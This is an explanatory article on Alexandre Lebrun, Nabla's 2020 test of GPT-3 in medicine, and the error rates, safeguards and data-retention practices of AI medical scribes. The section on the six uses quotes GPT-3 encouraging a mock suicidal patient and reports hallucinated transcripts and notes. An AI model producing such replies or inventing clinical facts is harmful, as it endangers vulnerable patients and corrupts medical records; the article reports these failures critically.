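# Alexandre Lebrun on the reliability of language models in medicine

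## Lebrun, Nabla and the 2020 test of GPT-3 in medicine

Alexandre Lebrun, also spelled Alex LeBrun, is an engineer and entrepreneur who has built conversational software since 2002. He co-founded Nabla, a company based in Paris and New York that is best known for its ambient scribe, software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note. Such products depend on large language models (LLMs), which are trained to predict the next piece of text and can then write, summarise and answer questions. Lebrun also runs AMI Labs, which the computer scientist Yann LeCun founded to develop world models, a different kind of AI meant to predict how a situation will change. Lebrun has a stake both in a product built on language models and in a company founded on the view that they fall short.

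Lebrun's warnings about language models in medicine draw on an experiment that Nabla ran in 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 was new. Three of his employees wrote it up, and he was still talking about it about three years later.

### From chatbots to Nabla and AMI Labs

Lebrun's first company, VirtuOz, made customer-service chatbots. In *From Zuck’s office to personalized healthcare*, an undated essay probably from 2022, Lebrun recalls expecting bots to replace most human service agents within five years. In a later podcast interview, Pear Healthcare Playbook's *Lessons from Alexandre Lebrun, CEO and Co-Founder of Nabla*, he called VirtuOz's product "very broken, but still helpful in a customer service context". Nuance Communications, a speech-recognition company, bought VirtuOz in 2012 according to Pear, or in 2013 according to the biography in 20VC's *Why No Models Today Will Be Used in a Year*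 (2023).

Lebrun's second company, Wit.ai, gave developers a tool that turned ordinary language into structured data. Facebook bought it in 2015. At Facebook, he persuaded Mark Zuckerberg to let him hire a few hundred human concierges for Facebook M, an assistant that combined their work with AI. After three years of research, M had never gone into production. Lebrun says this was because it had to be good at too many things and success was only loosely defined. He also headed engineering at Facebook's AI research lab, where he worked under LeCun and led the engineers who supported the scientists' experiments.

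He left Facebook in 2018 to build another assistant like M in a narrower field, and LeCun urged him to choose healthcare. Lebrun founded Nabla with Delphine Groll and Martin Raison. In April 2021 the company opened a digital clinic for women in France and the UK, partly to learn about medical care from its own doctors and patients. It later sold the clinic's software to other providers, and by 2023 it was testing automatic summaries of medical visits. The GPT-3 experiment came before all of these products.

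In December 2025 Nabla (2025) announced that Lebrun would step down as chief executive to lead AMI Labs. Fortune (2025) reported that LeCun, the new company's executive chairman, had named him on LinkedIn the same day. Groll ran Nabla's daily operations until 21 July 2026, when Nabla (2026) appointed Brian Manning, previously president of the health technology company Bamboo Health, as chief executive. Olsen (2026) also reported the appointment in *Nabla names new CEO as AI scribe looks to scale*. Lebrun remains Nabla's executive chairman and chief AI scientist, according to the company's leadership page, *Bringing clinicians back to patients*, although the July announcement gives the second title as "Chief AI Officer".

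### How GPT-3 wrote its answers

A machine learning engineer, a cardiovascular doctor and a product manager wrote *Doctor GPT-3*, the 2020 write-up of the test. Riera, Rousseau and Baudelaire describe the model as a "supercharged autocomplete system". It receives some text, called the context, and estimates which word or word fragment is likely to come next. Software then picks one, adds it to the context and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that OpenAI set by training the model on text from books and the internet.

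Training of this kind rewards a likely continuation. A true sentence is often a likely one, which is why the method works as well as it does, but no step checks the sentence against the facts. In a sentence about a drug dose, for example, the drug's name is followed by a number and a unit, and several numbers would look natural there. If the training text has not made the correct figure the most probable one, the model will supply another in equally confident wording. This is usually called hallucination, meaning output that reads well but states something false or unsupported by the source.

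The word was already in use for GPT-3 that summer. In an August blog post, *Is GPT3 useful for NLG*, the language generation researcher Reiter (2020) warned that the model "hallucinates" when it has to describe data. He thought nobody would use a system for that job unless it could guarantee 99.99% accuracy. He found it more plausible that GPT-3 could help human developers find alternative wordings.

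Temperature is a setting that controls how the software picks from the model's candidates. The model gives each candidate word *i* a score *z*, and the standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

*T* is the temperature, and the sum runs over all the candidates. If three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, then at a temperature of 0.9 the first word has a probability of about 70%, and the software picks one of the others in roughly three draws out of ten. As *T* falls towards zero, the probability of the first word rises towards 100%. The formula is undefined at zero, so by convention software always takes the top word there. Small differences can grow, because each chosen word becomes part of the context for the next. For example, an answer that happens to begin with "no" will usually go on to give reasons for "no".

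Riera and colleagues showed the effect with two examples. At a temperature of 0.9, the same input produced two answers that differed sharply in tone and contradicted each other. At 0, they reported, a similar input always gave the same straightforward answer. Because the two inputs were not identical, the examples illustrate the effect but are not a controlled comparison. They do agree with the mathematics. A low temperature makes the software give nearly the same output every time for the same input. It does not improve accuracy, because if the top-ranked word is wrong, the software will pick it on every run. It also does not prevent changes in wording from affecting the output, and the team found that two phrasings of one question could bring very different answers.

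The team also tried two settings that discourage the model from repeating words and subjects. The model's manner seemed friendlier and more empathic with these penalties on, and cold with them off. One might expect a medical tool to do better without them, since abrupt changes of subject confuse patients and repetition can help them learn.

### The six uses

The team tested GPT-3 on six healthcare tasks, ranked roughly from least to most medically sensitive. OpenAI's guidelines already classed healthcare as high-stakes and listed diagnosis as an unsupported use.

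GPT-3 seemed able to book an appointment at first, but a few messages after a patient had set a 6pm limit, it offered 7pm. For the insurance task, the team gave the model a four-page table of benefits that listed patient charges (copays) of $10 for an X-ray and $20 for an MRI scan. GPT-3 found the X-ray charge but could not add up the charges for several exams.

The authors thought mental health support was probably one of the best uses for GPT-3, because ELIZA, a program from 1966, had managed a human touch with only pattern-matching rules. Unlike ELIZA, GPT-3 was not limited to replies fixed by rules. In the best-known exchange, quoted in AI News' *Medical chatbot using OpenAI’s GPT-3 told a fake patient to kill themselves* (2020), a mock patient wrote of feeling very bad and wanting to die by suicide. GPT-3 replied that it was sorry and could help. When the patient asked whether to go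 ahead, it answered, "I think you should."

In a milder conversation, the tester wrote that they felt sad and didn't know what to do, according to The Register's *Researchers made an OpenAI GPT-3 medical chatbot as an experiment* (2020). GPT-3 suggested taking a walk, visiting a friend and recycling old gadgets to reduce pollution. Riera and colleagues found the reasoning convoluted but "actually quite sensible".

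The fourth task, medical documentation, is closest to Nabla's later business. The team wanted GPT-3 to simplify reports for patients and condense long histories for doctors. They found that it made dangerous oversimplifications and had trouble connecting causes with consequences.

In the fifth task, the model answered questions a doctor might look up about scientific facts, drug doses and prescriptions. Its answers were grammatical but often wrong, and it gave no references that a physician could check. Of the two sample answers in the write-up, one was right and the other wrong. The authors worried that a tired doctor in an emergency department might mistake a well-formed sentence for a medically sound one.

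The test ended with diagnosis. In one case, a little girl had a fever that the authors read as a sign of ethmoiditis, an infection of the sinuses between the eyes. GPT-3 ignored the fever and mentioned a rash she did not have. In another case, it missed a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can kill. *GPT-3 Is No MD*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that the model recommended stretches when the patient needed an emergency room.

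The authors concluded that GPT-3 could be right but could also be very wrong, and that "this inconsistency is just not viable in healthcare". They thought light conversation with exhausted doctors was the one job it was ready for. They expected language models to improve quickly and probably bring gains such as automatic consultation summaries, and wrote that Nabla was working on it.

### How much the test can show

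Riera and colleagues published a handful of selected dialogues and measured no error rate, so their test shows that GPT-3 could give a dangerous answer, such as the suicide reply, but not how often it would do so. They judged specialised symptom checkers such as Ada and Babylon better for diagnosis, but did not report testing them and GPT-3 on the same cases.

This matters more for some of the six tasks than for others. A single reply like the one above is a good reason not to use a chatbot to talk to suicidal patients unsupervised, however rare such replies are. For summaries that a doctor reads before using, the decision depends on how many errors the model makes and how many the doctor catches. The 2020 test has no figures for either.

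GPT-3 was also tested as a general text predictor, with instructions and a few examples but no further training for medicine or safe conversation. Developers later added a training stage in which people compare a chatbot's answers and the preferred ones shape its behaviour. Lebrun explained this process to Pear Healthcare Playbook, using ChatGPT as the example. The 2020 transcripts are good evidence of how an early model failed, but they are not evidence about the models of 2026.

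LeCun cited the test almost at once, in a Facebook post of 27 October 2020, to support his view that GPT-3 was "not very good" at dialogue. He compared scaling up language models to building high-altitude aeroplanes to reach the moon. The Next Web's *Facebook’s chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is ‘not very good’* (2020) noted that two of his former Facebook colleagues had co-founded Nabla. LeCun had also read drafts of the write-up, as its authors acknowledge, and Nabla describes him as a founding investor. These ties don't make the transcripts less genuine, but they mean that his endorsement was not an outside check on them. A few failed dialogues with one model also cannot settle whether larger or better-trained models would fail in the same way.

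No real patient took part. The Register noted at the time that Nabla had built the chatbot for mock scenarios and did not intend it for production. Even so, *Incident 287* in the volunteer-edited AI Incident Database still lists "Nabla customers" as the party allegedly harmed. The database's editors have since downgraded the entry from an incident to an "issue".

### The later retellings

Lebrun gives his own version in the Pear interview. The page is undated, but the interview most likely dates from mid-2023. Pear VC's *Health Playbook* lists it directly after an episode with the health executive Farzad Mostashari, which McKesson Ventures' *Lessons from Farzad Mostashari, CEO and Co-Founder of Aledade* (2023) publicised on 20 June 2023.

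Pear Healthcare Playbook reports that Nabla built a chatbot to work as a physician. The chatbot was very credible at first, but after five minutes it told a test patient "you should kill yourself", which "came out of nowhere". In the 2020 accounts, however, the exchange was part of a test of mental health support, the patient brought up suicide in the opening message, and the chatbot was answering a direct question when it encouraged suicide. Nabla ran many experiments, so Lebrun may have had another session in mind, though no published account describes one. The words "came out of nowhere" may not even be his, since they appear in the interviewer's summary and not in the passages quoted from him.

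The difference affects what a developer should do. If a model can become dangerous without any cue, someone has to monitor every conversation in full. But any service that offers emotional support can expect questions about suicide, and a simple rule could pass those messages to a human. The documented failure was therefore easier to guard against than the one in the retelling. It was also more damning, because the model failed when a patient most needed a safe answer.

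Lebrun told Pear that generative AI is "technically deterministic" but "in practice, it's not really deterministic". In principle, the model's calculation gives the same scores for the same context. Much of the unpredictability in practice comes from random selection at higher temperatures, but the output is hard to predict even at temperature zero because it is sensitive to wording.

*Doctors are drowning in paperwork. Some companies claim AI can help*, a 2023 piece from the American broadcaster NPR carried by MPR News, introduced a different error. It attributes the recycling advice to the Nabla team's early experiments with ChatGPT. But the same advice is in the 2020 write-up, where the model is GPT-3, and ChatGPT did not come out until late 2022. The attribution is in the reporter's words, so the mistake may not have been Lebrun's. The error made a fault from 2020 look like one in the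 chatbot that doctors were then starting to try.

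## Clinical notes: how much error he accepts and who catches it

In 2023 Lebrun argued that language models were too dangerous to talk to patients unsupervised but could safely help with doctors' notes. One reason is that a scribe works from the visit itself, so someone can check each statement in the note against the conversation. A chatbot answering a medical question relies on what it learned in training. Lebrun told Pear Healthcare Playbook that the ambient audio was enough for Nabla to work out what a good medical assistant would write. The argument is weaker for anything nobody says aloud, such as a rash that the doctor sees but does not mention.

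His second premise is that the model only condenses the conversation. MPR News, which carried the NPR piece in April 2023, reported that he was training the software to summarise without adding any interpretation, and that he believed this strict rule would reduce errors. The rule is hard to keep. An American Medical Association article, *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day*, describes two mistakes by an ambient scribe at The Permanente Medical Group. One physician mentioned scheduling a prostate exam, and the scribe recorded that the exam had taken place. Another discussed problems with a patient's hands, feet and mouth, and the scribe recorded hand, foot and mouth disease, a viral infection.

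Lebrun also planned to do more than condense conversations. He told Pear that a nice note was the easy 80% of the problem and the hard part was getting the diagnosis codes, procedure codes and billing right. Choosing a code requires judging what the conversation meant medically.

Much therefore depends on the third premise, that the clinician who was present checks the draft. Lebrun told NPR that the doctor "will validate with one click". In replies on the forum Hacker News in 2023, where he posts as ar7hur, he said that doctors see the changes before the software updates the record. The objection there was that reviewers will miss plausible errors. The prostate exam is a good example, because a doctor skimming the note would find a sensible sentence on the right subject. A regulator may not have vetted the software either. Lebrun said Nabla would seek certification from the US Food and Drug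 Administration, but that the note-taking system in its simplest form did not require it.

He rejected the remote editing used by earlier scribe products, which sent the AI's draft abroad for a person to correct. He told Pear this took several hours. Doctors wanted to close the file straight after the visit and hated reopening it after dinner. Having the treating clinician check the draft removes the delay, and the clinician remembers the visit. But the clinician is busy and uses the software to spend less time on notes, whereas the remote editor's job was to find mistakes.

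### Wrong 1% of the time, right 99% of the time

Pear VC (2023) lists the Pear interview among its posts for June 2023, about two months after the NPR piece. In the interview, Lebrun said that "being wrong 1% of the time is not possible in healthcare". In April he had said of Nabla's summaries that "99% of the time it's right and it works". Taken literally, these statements mean that the summaries had the error rate he later ruled out.

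The remarks were about different things, however. In June he was talking about healthcare AI in general, and then about a chatbot for patients, where he would not accept "even 0.1% mistakes". He thought one in a million was too many for a reply like the one that encouraged suicide. In April he was describing a draft that a doctor would read. The two statements are compatible if the strict limit applies to the finished record and the review removes enough of the draft's errors:

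share of records with an error = share of drafts with an error × share of those errors that clinicians miss

An invented example shows how much depends on the last term. Suppose that 1% of 9 million notes contain one error each, for 90,000 errors in total. If clinicians catch nine in ten, 9,000 notes still contain an error. That is 0.1% of all the notes, a rate Lebrun would not accept in a chatbot. For the rate to fall to one in a million, clinicians could miss only one error in every 10,000.

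A wrong pronoun does far less harm than a reply encouraging suicide, so it would be reasonable to tolerate more wrong pronouns. Lebrun didn't set separate limits for minor and serious errors in either interview. Review can reconcile the 1% and the 99% only if clinicians catch nearly all of the errors that matter, and he gave no figure for how many they catch.

### Nabla's safeguards

The fullest account of Nabla's checks is *How Nabla uses Whisper* (Nabla, 2024), published on 28 October. Nabla's blog credits it to Martin Raison, the chief technology officer, so the wording is not Lebrun's. Whisper is OpenAI's speech-to-text model.

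The first safeguard is the speech model. To suppress hallucinations and get medical terms right, Nabla trained its own version of Whisper on 7,000 hours of hand-annotated medical visits. Nabla said this took three years and $5 million.

After a language model has drafted the note from the transcript, the software fact-checks it automatically. It splits the note into single statements, and a language model searches the transcript and the patient's other information for proof of each one. Nabla accepts only statements with "definitive proof".

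This can catch a claim that the drafting model made up, but not an error already in the transcript. Suppose a doctor says "fifteen milligrams" and the speech model transcribes it as "fifty". The note then lists 50 mg, and the statement passes because the checker finds "fifty" in the transcript. The patient's other information, such as an earlier prescription for 15 mg, might expose the mistake, but for a new drug there may be nothing to compare. The check as Nabla describes it also misses omissions, because it only examines statements that are in the note.

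Professional medical scribes also evaluate each new version of the model that writes the notes. They can find faults that recur across many notes, but they do not see the note a doctor is about to sign.

The treating clinician catches errors in the note. Nabla reminds users to review and edit each note before exporting it, and argues that they do so soon after the visit, with the same first-hand memory they would have used to write it. Because Nabla does not keep the audio by default, that memory is usually the only remaining check on the transcript.

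Finally, Nabla monitors users' edits and complaints, which it calls "a precise measure of real-world performance". Like the review, this monitoring only catches errors that someone notices. The same limit applies to Nabla's statement that, over 9 million visits and with feedback from nearly 10,000 physicians, hallucination had "never been reported as a significant issue".

In an undated listing for its Chrome extension, Nabla cites the fact that users edit only 5% of its notes as proof of "outstanding accuracy". The figure could equally mean that users review the notes lightly. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an Australian hospital trial of an ambient scribe, clinicians accepted 58% of its outputs unchanged and modified or rejected the rest. The products and settings may differ too much to tell which group reviewed more carefully. An edit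 rate is informative only if someone has separately counted the errors.

### The Whisper dispute of October 2024

Nabla wrote that post in response to criticism of Whisper, much of which drew on *Careless Whisper*, a study by Koenecke, Choi and colleagues presented in June 2024. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each. They ran the segments through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. Because invented text tended to change between runs, even at a temperature of zero, they used a program to find segments where the two transcripts differed and contained more words than the speaker had said, then checked these by hand.

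The researchers confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4%. In one, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper added a line about softened butter in a large mixing bowl. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others, and segments with longer pauses were more likely to contain hallucinations. Of the hallucinated transcripts, 38% contained something the researchers considered harmful, such as violence or a made-up health condition. The true rate was probably higher, because the method missed any hallucination that was the same in both transcriptions.

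On 26 October 2024, the Associated Press (AP) connected this to Nabla. *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024) reported that over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using Nabla's Whisper-based tool. Healthcare Brew's *OpenAI's transcription tool Whisper makes up words patients have never said* later gave these as figures for Whisper itself. Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*, so the AP investigation was not independent of that study.

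Burke and Schellmann did add new testimony that a University of Michigan researcher had found hallucinations in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings he inspected, and that another transcript mentioned a non-existent drug, "hyperactivated antibiotics". They did not report a faulty note from Nabla. They were concerned that hospitals were using a tool built on a model with a known fault, and that nobody could check its transcripts against the audio because Nabla had erased it.

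Nabla (2024) replied on 30 October with *Assessing the reliability of Nabla’s speech-to-text engine*, also by Raison. The company had run the 187 failing clips through its own model. Human reviewers compared the output with the correct transcripts in three passes and found no hallucinations.

Zero failures in 187 trials does not mean a failure rate of zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate *p* at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

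(1 − p)^187 = 0.05, so p ≈ 1.6%

The test is therefore consistent with any failure rate up to about 1.6% on clips of this kind. Even 1.6% would be a large improvement on Whisper, which had failed on every one of these clips in at least one of its two runs. But the result does not justify Nabla's claim that its model is "immune" to the faults the study described.

The choice of clips limits the result more than their number does. The researchers had selected them because Whisper failed on them, and a model with different weaknesses would fail on different clips. Koenecke and colleagues had already run the same 187 clips through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, and found no comparable hallucinations. Nabla's perfect score therefore put it level with these competitors. Whisper itself failed on only 12 of the clips when they ran it again in December 2023.

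It was still a fair answer to the charge that Nabla had inherited Whisper's fault. Measuring how often Nabla's model makes its own errors would require new recordings, preferably of medical visits. Koenecke similarly told Healthcare Brew that outside auditors should use speech that is new to the model, including speech from non-native speakers and people with speech disorders.

Nabla also said it was working to publish the code for its experiment and would update the post. A May 2026 copy of the post still has the promise but no link to the code. Nabla may have released it elsewhere, but outsiders can't repeat the test from the post alone.

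### Error rates in finished notes

A language model can still write a bad note from a perfect transcript. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, tested the writing step separately by giving GPT-4 transcripts of primary care consultations. They produced 450 notes in 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, and recruited 50 doctors to check the notes sentence by sentence.

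| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors found | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |

A major error was one that could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it. Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major, but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations.

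These percentages count sentences, and the average note had 29, so there were about two hallucinated sentences for every five notes. Lebrun did not say what his 99% counted. If 99% of sentences are right and errors fall at random, about a quarter of 29-sentence notes will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^29 ≈ 25%). If he meant that 99% of whole notes were right, Nabla in 2023 was far more accurate than the GPT-4 system in this study.

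The results also varied greatly with the instructions. One version produced 4 major hallucinations in 25 notes, while another, which had GPT-4 extract single facts from the transcript before writing, produced 25. This shows that an extra processing step can make things worse, but it isn't evidence against Nabla's fact check, which splits the finished note instead. One of the best versions had 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions in 25 notes. Asgari and colleagues compare this favourably with an earlier estimate of one error and four omissions per human-written note. But they were refining prompts for their own product on a small set of transcripts, and the best versions might do worse on new ones.

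*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) tested seven commercial scribes on eight recorded consultations and also found that omissions were the main problem. In a study led by the Veterans Health Administration, described by NEJM Clinician, 11 scribes from undisclosed vendors and three human clinicians wrote notes on five simulated visits, and six raters scored the notes without knowing who had written which. HealthDay, apparently reporting the same study, says the AI notes scored lower in all five cases, with the largest gap in thoroughness. Rereading the draft is a weaker safeguard against omissions than against false sentences, because the doctor has to remember what should be there.

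The most direct evidence on Nabla comes from a randomised trial at UCLA. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac, Turner and colleagues assigned 238 doctors to Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or their usual methods for two months from November 2024. Nabla reduced the time doctors spent writing notes by 9.5% compared with the control group. Doctors reported seeing clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", averaging 2.8 for Nabla and 2.7 for DAX on a five-point scale. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the most common errors were omissions and wrong pronouns, and there was one mild safety event.

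The scores record doctors' impressions and leave out any error that no one noticed. They show that reviewers were finding real mistakes in 2024, but not what share of mistakes gets through, which is the figure missing from the calculation above. John Mafi, the trial's senior author, said the technology needs "active physician oversight, not passive acceptance", which requires more of a doctor than one click. Users in another study, *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, also considered their scribe safe as long as someone examined every note.

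Nabla's press release, *NEJM AI Trial Reports Efficiency Gains for Physicians* (2025), quotes Lebrun calling the trial "an encouraging milestone". The release reports the time saved but leaves out the inaccuracies and the safety event.

### Whether the review will stay

Nabla has not promised to keep clinicians' review of notes permanently. In October 2024 it told the AP that its model currently required clinicians to edit and approve notes quickly, but that this could change. This is Burke and Schellmann's wording, and they attribute the statement to the company, not to Lebrun. In January 2026 Axios (2026) reported that Lebrun said AMI Labs and Nabla wanted to take scribes "from copilots to full automation". He may have meant automating more of the work around a visit, and not necessarily that clinicians would stop reading the notes.

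Nabla's *Human in the Loop or Human in the Way?* (2026) reports a more cautious view from a panel at the health technology conference HIMSS. The page is dated 13 March, though Nabla's article lists give 22 April. Ed Lee, the company's chief medical officer, moderated, and Lebrun is not quoted. Bita Behrouzi, an internist at Maine Medical Center, pointed to research in which AI alone sometimes did better than AI and clinicians together. She blamed a lack of training, which can lead clinicians to override correct suggestions, but she did not want to remove clinicians from the process. Most of the health leaders expected clinicians to keep the final authority.

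An argument for dropping clinicians' review of notes would need evidence that they introduce more errors than they remove. Without the review, every error in the draft would go into the record, and 99% accuracy would no longer meet the standard Lebrun set in June 2023.

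## Patient privacy and whether recordings should be kept

By default, Nabla keeps no audio of a visit, so a clinician who reviews its draft has to work largely from memory. Nabla says this protects patients, but it also removes the best evidence of what anyone said. In 2023 Lebrun made a broader promise on Hacker News, writing that Nabla stored no audio, transcript or note and erased the data after each consultation.

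### Where the data went

Clément Baudelaire, a product manager who had co-written the GPT-3 test, explained how Nabla's software handles data in *All you need to know about Nabla's privacy and security features* (2023), a post published that March and updated in April 2024. According to the post, the doctor clicks a button to start capturing the conversation. An outside speech-to-text service transcribes it live, language models turn the transcript into a structured note, and the doctor exports the note to the patient's record. Nabla processes the audio in chunks and discards each one, so it never holds the full recording. This is consistent with an April 2023 MPR News report that the tool did not record the conversation. MPR News also reported that doctors told patients about the tool in advance.

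Nabla's older help page *What happens to patient data?* supports Lebrun's promise. According to the page, Nabla stored no patient data and "everything remains within your web browser". That can only be true of storage, because the 2023 product relied on services from Google and OpenAI, which had to receive the conversation to process it. The page also mentions de-identifying health information to generate the notes. But software can't mask a name in a transcript until the transcript exists, so the speech service presumably received the patient's name and voice.

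The debate about this promise often confuses four things, including storing data and processing it. Storing data means keeping a copy after the task is done. Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, processing covers any operation on personal data, from collecting it to erasing it. Transcribing a sentence and discarding the audio a second later is therefore processing, even if nobody stores anything.

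Pseudonymising means replacing identifying details with placeholders. In Baudelaire's example, a numbered tag replaces the name in "My name is Clément". The rest of the text stays, so someone who knew about a patient's rare illness might still recognise the patient. European law generally treats pseudonymised text as personal data, unlike anonymised text, from which nobody can reasonably identify the person. Reusing data means using it for a new purpose, such as training a model on notes that a doctor made to treat a patient.

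### The right to reuse data

Users on Hacker News objected that Nabla's contract reserved a right to reuse data for research, which seemed odd for a company that erased everything. Someone at Nabla posting as l5t, not Lebrun, replied that the clause covered data that future versions of the product might store.

Later versions did store data, and by April 2024 Nabla was keeping transcripts and notes for 14 days by default. Nabla's *DATA PROTECTION AGREEMENT* of 30 April 2024 contains the broad wording that users had objected to. It allowed Nabla to reuse the data "processed within the framework of the Contract" for research and development, and to improve its models for this or any other Nabla product. Contrary to l5t's description, this right was not limited to stored data, because processing includes handling data without keeping it. The customer had to guarantee that patients had been informed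 and had consented where the law required it.

A week earlier, Baudelaire's update had described a narrower practice. Nabla trained its models on feedback that doctors chose to send, and doctors could attach the note and transcript. Software first masked the 18 kinds of identifier listed in HIPAA, the US health privacy law, including names, dates and phone numbers. Nabla then kept the masked text permanently. An organisation could switch off the feedback feature.

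The contract therefore permitted more than Nabla said it was doing. Neither document shows that the company used this broader permission, but a customer would have had little protection if Nabla had changed its practice. American customers had a similar clause. Nabla's *BUSINESS ASSOCIATE AGREEMENT*, an undated contract that was online in April 2024, let the company reuse protected health information. It also exempted the reused data from Nabla's duty to return or destroy patient data when the contract ended.

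### The objection to deleting audio

The Associated Press investigation of October 2024 shifted attention from the data Nabla might keep to the recordings it deleted. Martin Raison, the chief technology officer, told Burke and Schellmann that Nabla erased the audio for "data safety reasons". "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth," said William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI that February over concerns about its direction. He saw a danger if nobody double-checked the transcripts or clinicians could not go back to the recording.

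Nabla answered two days later that storing full recordings by default "would raise more ethics and privacy problems than it would solve". Instead, clinicians could let the company store the audio of a particular visit for later review, if their employer's policy allowed it and the patient consented. Nabla based this on "overwhelming feedback" from clinicians, but gave no figures and did not mention asking patients. Clinicians have their own interest in whether recordings are kept, since a recording could be used for or against them in a malpractice claim.

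The privacy gain is still considerable. Nabla's 9 million visits took place over 24 months, an average of about 12,300 a day. If every customer used the default settings, with 14 days of storage and another seven in backups, a breach would expose transcripts and notes from about 260,000 visits:

9,000,000 × 21/730 ≈ 259,000

That is about 3% of the visits that would have been at risk if Nabla had kept everything. The true figure depends on how fast usage was growing and on customers' settings.

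Deleting recordings also deprives developers of training data. Nabla trained its speech model on 7,000 hours of recorded visits, which somebody had to keep. Nabla does not say in its post where the recordings came from.

### A wrong dose, three weeks later

Suppose a patient has been taking 50 mg of a drug for three weeks when a pharmacist notices that the dose should be 15 mg. The signed note also lists 50 mg. The doctor may have said the wrong number, the speech model may have transcribed it incorrectly, the language model may have changed it while writing the note, or the doctor may have introduced the error while editing.

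If a note wrongly gives a dose as "fifty", an investigator can use the audio to check whether the scribe copied the doctor's error or the doctor said "fifteen" and the mistake came later. The recording establishes what people said, but not which dose was right. A leak would expose the patient's voice and the whole conversation, including remarks that the doctor left out of the note and anything a relative said in the room.

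With only the transcript, the investigator can find errors that entered after transcription. If the transcript has "fifteen" and the note has 50 mg, the error came from writing or editing the note. If the transcript also has "fifty", the investigator can't tell whether the speaker misspoke or the transcription was wrong. Nabla's automated fact check has the same limitation. A leaked transcript would expose almost everything the audio would, except the voice, though names and dates are easier to mask in text.

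With only the signed note, the investigator can compare the dose with the prescription, the pharmacy's records and the usual range for the drug. That may be enough to correct the treatment, but not to find the cause of the mistake. If the software was at fault, the hospital would not learn that other patients' notes might contain the same mistake. A leaked note would reveal the patient's diagnosis and medicines. The hospital has to keep the note regardless, so deleting Nabla's copy removes only one place it could leak from.

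Under the default settings in Baudelaire's post, only the signed note would remain. Nabla removes the transcript from the application after 14 days, and the backup expires seven days later, three weeks after the visit. A clinic worried about late discoveries could choose a longer retention period. If the doctor had sent the transcript as feedback, a masked copy containing the dose would remain, but it would be hard to match to the patient without a name or date.

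Saunders's remark is too strong here, since the pharmacist caught the error without any audio. His argument is stronger for errors that nobody has noticed. To estimate how common those are, a hospital could record a random sample of visits with the patients' consent, compare the recordings with the signed notes, and then delete them. Nabla's opt-in recordings are not a random sample, because clinicians choose the visits. They also choose before anyone knows a note will contain an error, so the visit with the wrong dose would probably have no recording.

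Other health systems keep recordings briefly. UCSF Health deletes them within 30 days, so the audio might still exist when the pharmacist called three weeks later. UChicago Medicine keeps them for a week at most and often deletes them the same day, according to *AI in the exam room*, so the audio would be gone. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* suggests wording in which the clinician promises the patient to delete the recording after checking that the notes are accurate. This is a sensible compromise if the clinician can play the audio back during the review. The clinician could then catch the wrong dose on the day of the visit, but there would be no recording to check when the pharmacist called.

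Even if recordings are kept, patients may not be able to hear them. In one of the first US rulings on the question, a Washington judge treated exam-room audio as administrative material, like handwritten notes, according to the AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* describes a patient's legal fight for the recording of a telehealth visit and suggests more such disputes could follow.

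### Nabla's terms since 2023

Nabla now stores more than Lebrun described in 2023, but its European contract gives it a narrower right to reuse what it stores.

| | 2023 | April 2024 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | Not stored, according to Lebrun | Not stored | Not stored by default; clinicians may opt in |
| Transcripts and notes | Erased after each consultation, according to Lebrun | 14 days by default, plus 7 in backups | 14 days by default |
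| Reuse under the European contract | Right to reuse data for research | Any data processed under the contract | Anonymised reports that the clinician or clinic selects |

The move to 14 days gave doctors time to review, edit and export their notes. Nabla did not update all its explanations at the same time. In April 2024, a Nabla help page still described the last 14 days of visits as "locally stored", while according to Baudelaire's post, the company stored transcripts and notes on its infrastructure at Google and Microsoft.

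Nabla's *DATA PROTECTION AGREEMENT* of 20 May 2025 changed the reuse clause. Nabla now needs express permission from the data controller, normally the healthcare professional, who alone decides which reports to share. Nabla must anonymise the reports before using them to improve the product, and the customer must tell patients that this may happen. These terms address most of the objection raised on Hacker News, although patients do not choose which reports Nabla receives. The agreement is written for the GDPR, so it does not show that American customers got the same change.

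Nabla stores no audio by default and keeps medical data or notes for 14 days, a period that customers can change, according to its *HIPAA* help page (online in June 2026) and its trust centre (online in November 2026). Clinicians can still send feedback that may include de-identified data. Google hosts American customers' data in the US and all other customers' data in Belgium, and Microsoft's Azure handles speech-to-text.

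### Consent and the lawsuits

Some patients object to sharing the conversation at all, even if a company deletes the recording quickly. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California state lawmaker, told Burke and Schellmann that at her child's doctor's appointment in 2024, she had refused to sign a form allowing the health network to share the audio with vendors including Microsoft Azure. She did not want for-profit companies to have such intimate conversations.

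In late November 2025, a man filed a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare in San Diego. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* reports his claim that a clinic recorded his July appointment without his consent, using an AI scribe from Abridge, one of Nabla's competitors. He found out by reading his medical notes. California generally requires everyone in such a conversation to agree to a recording.

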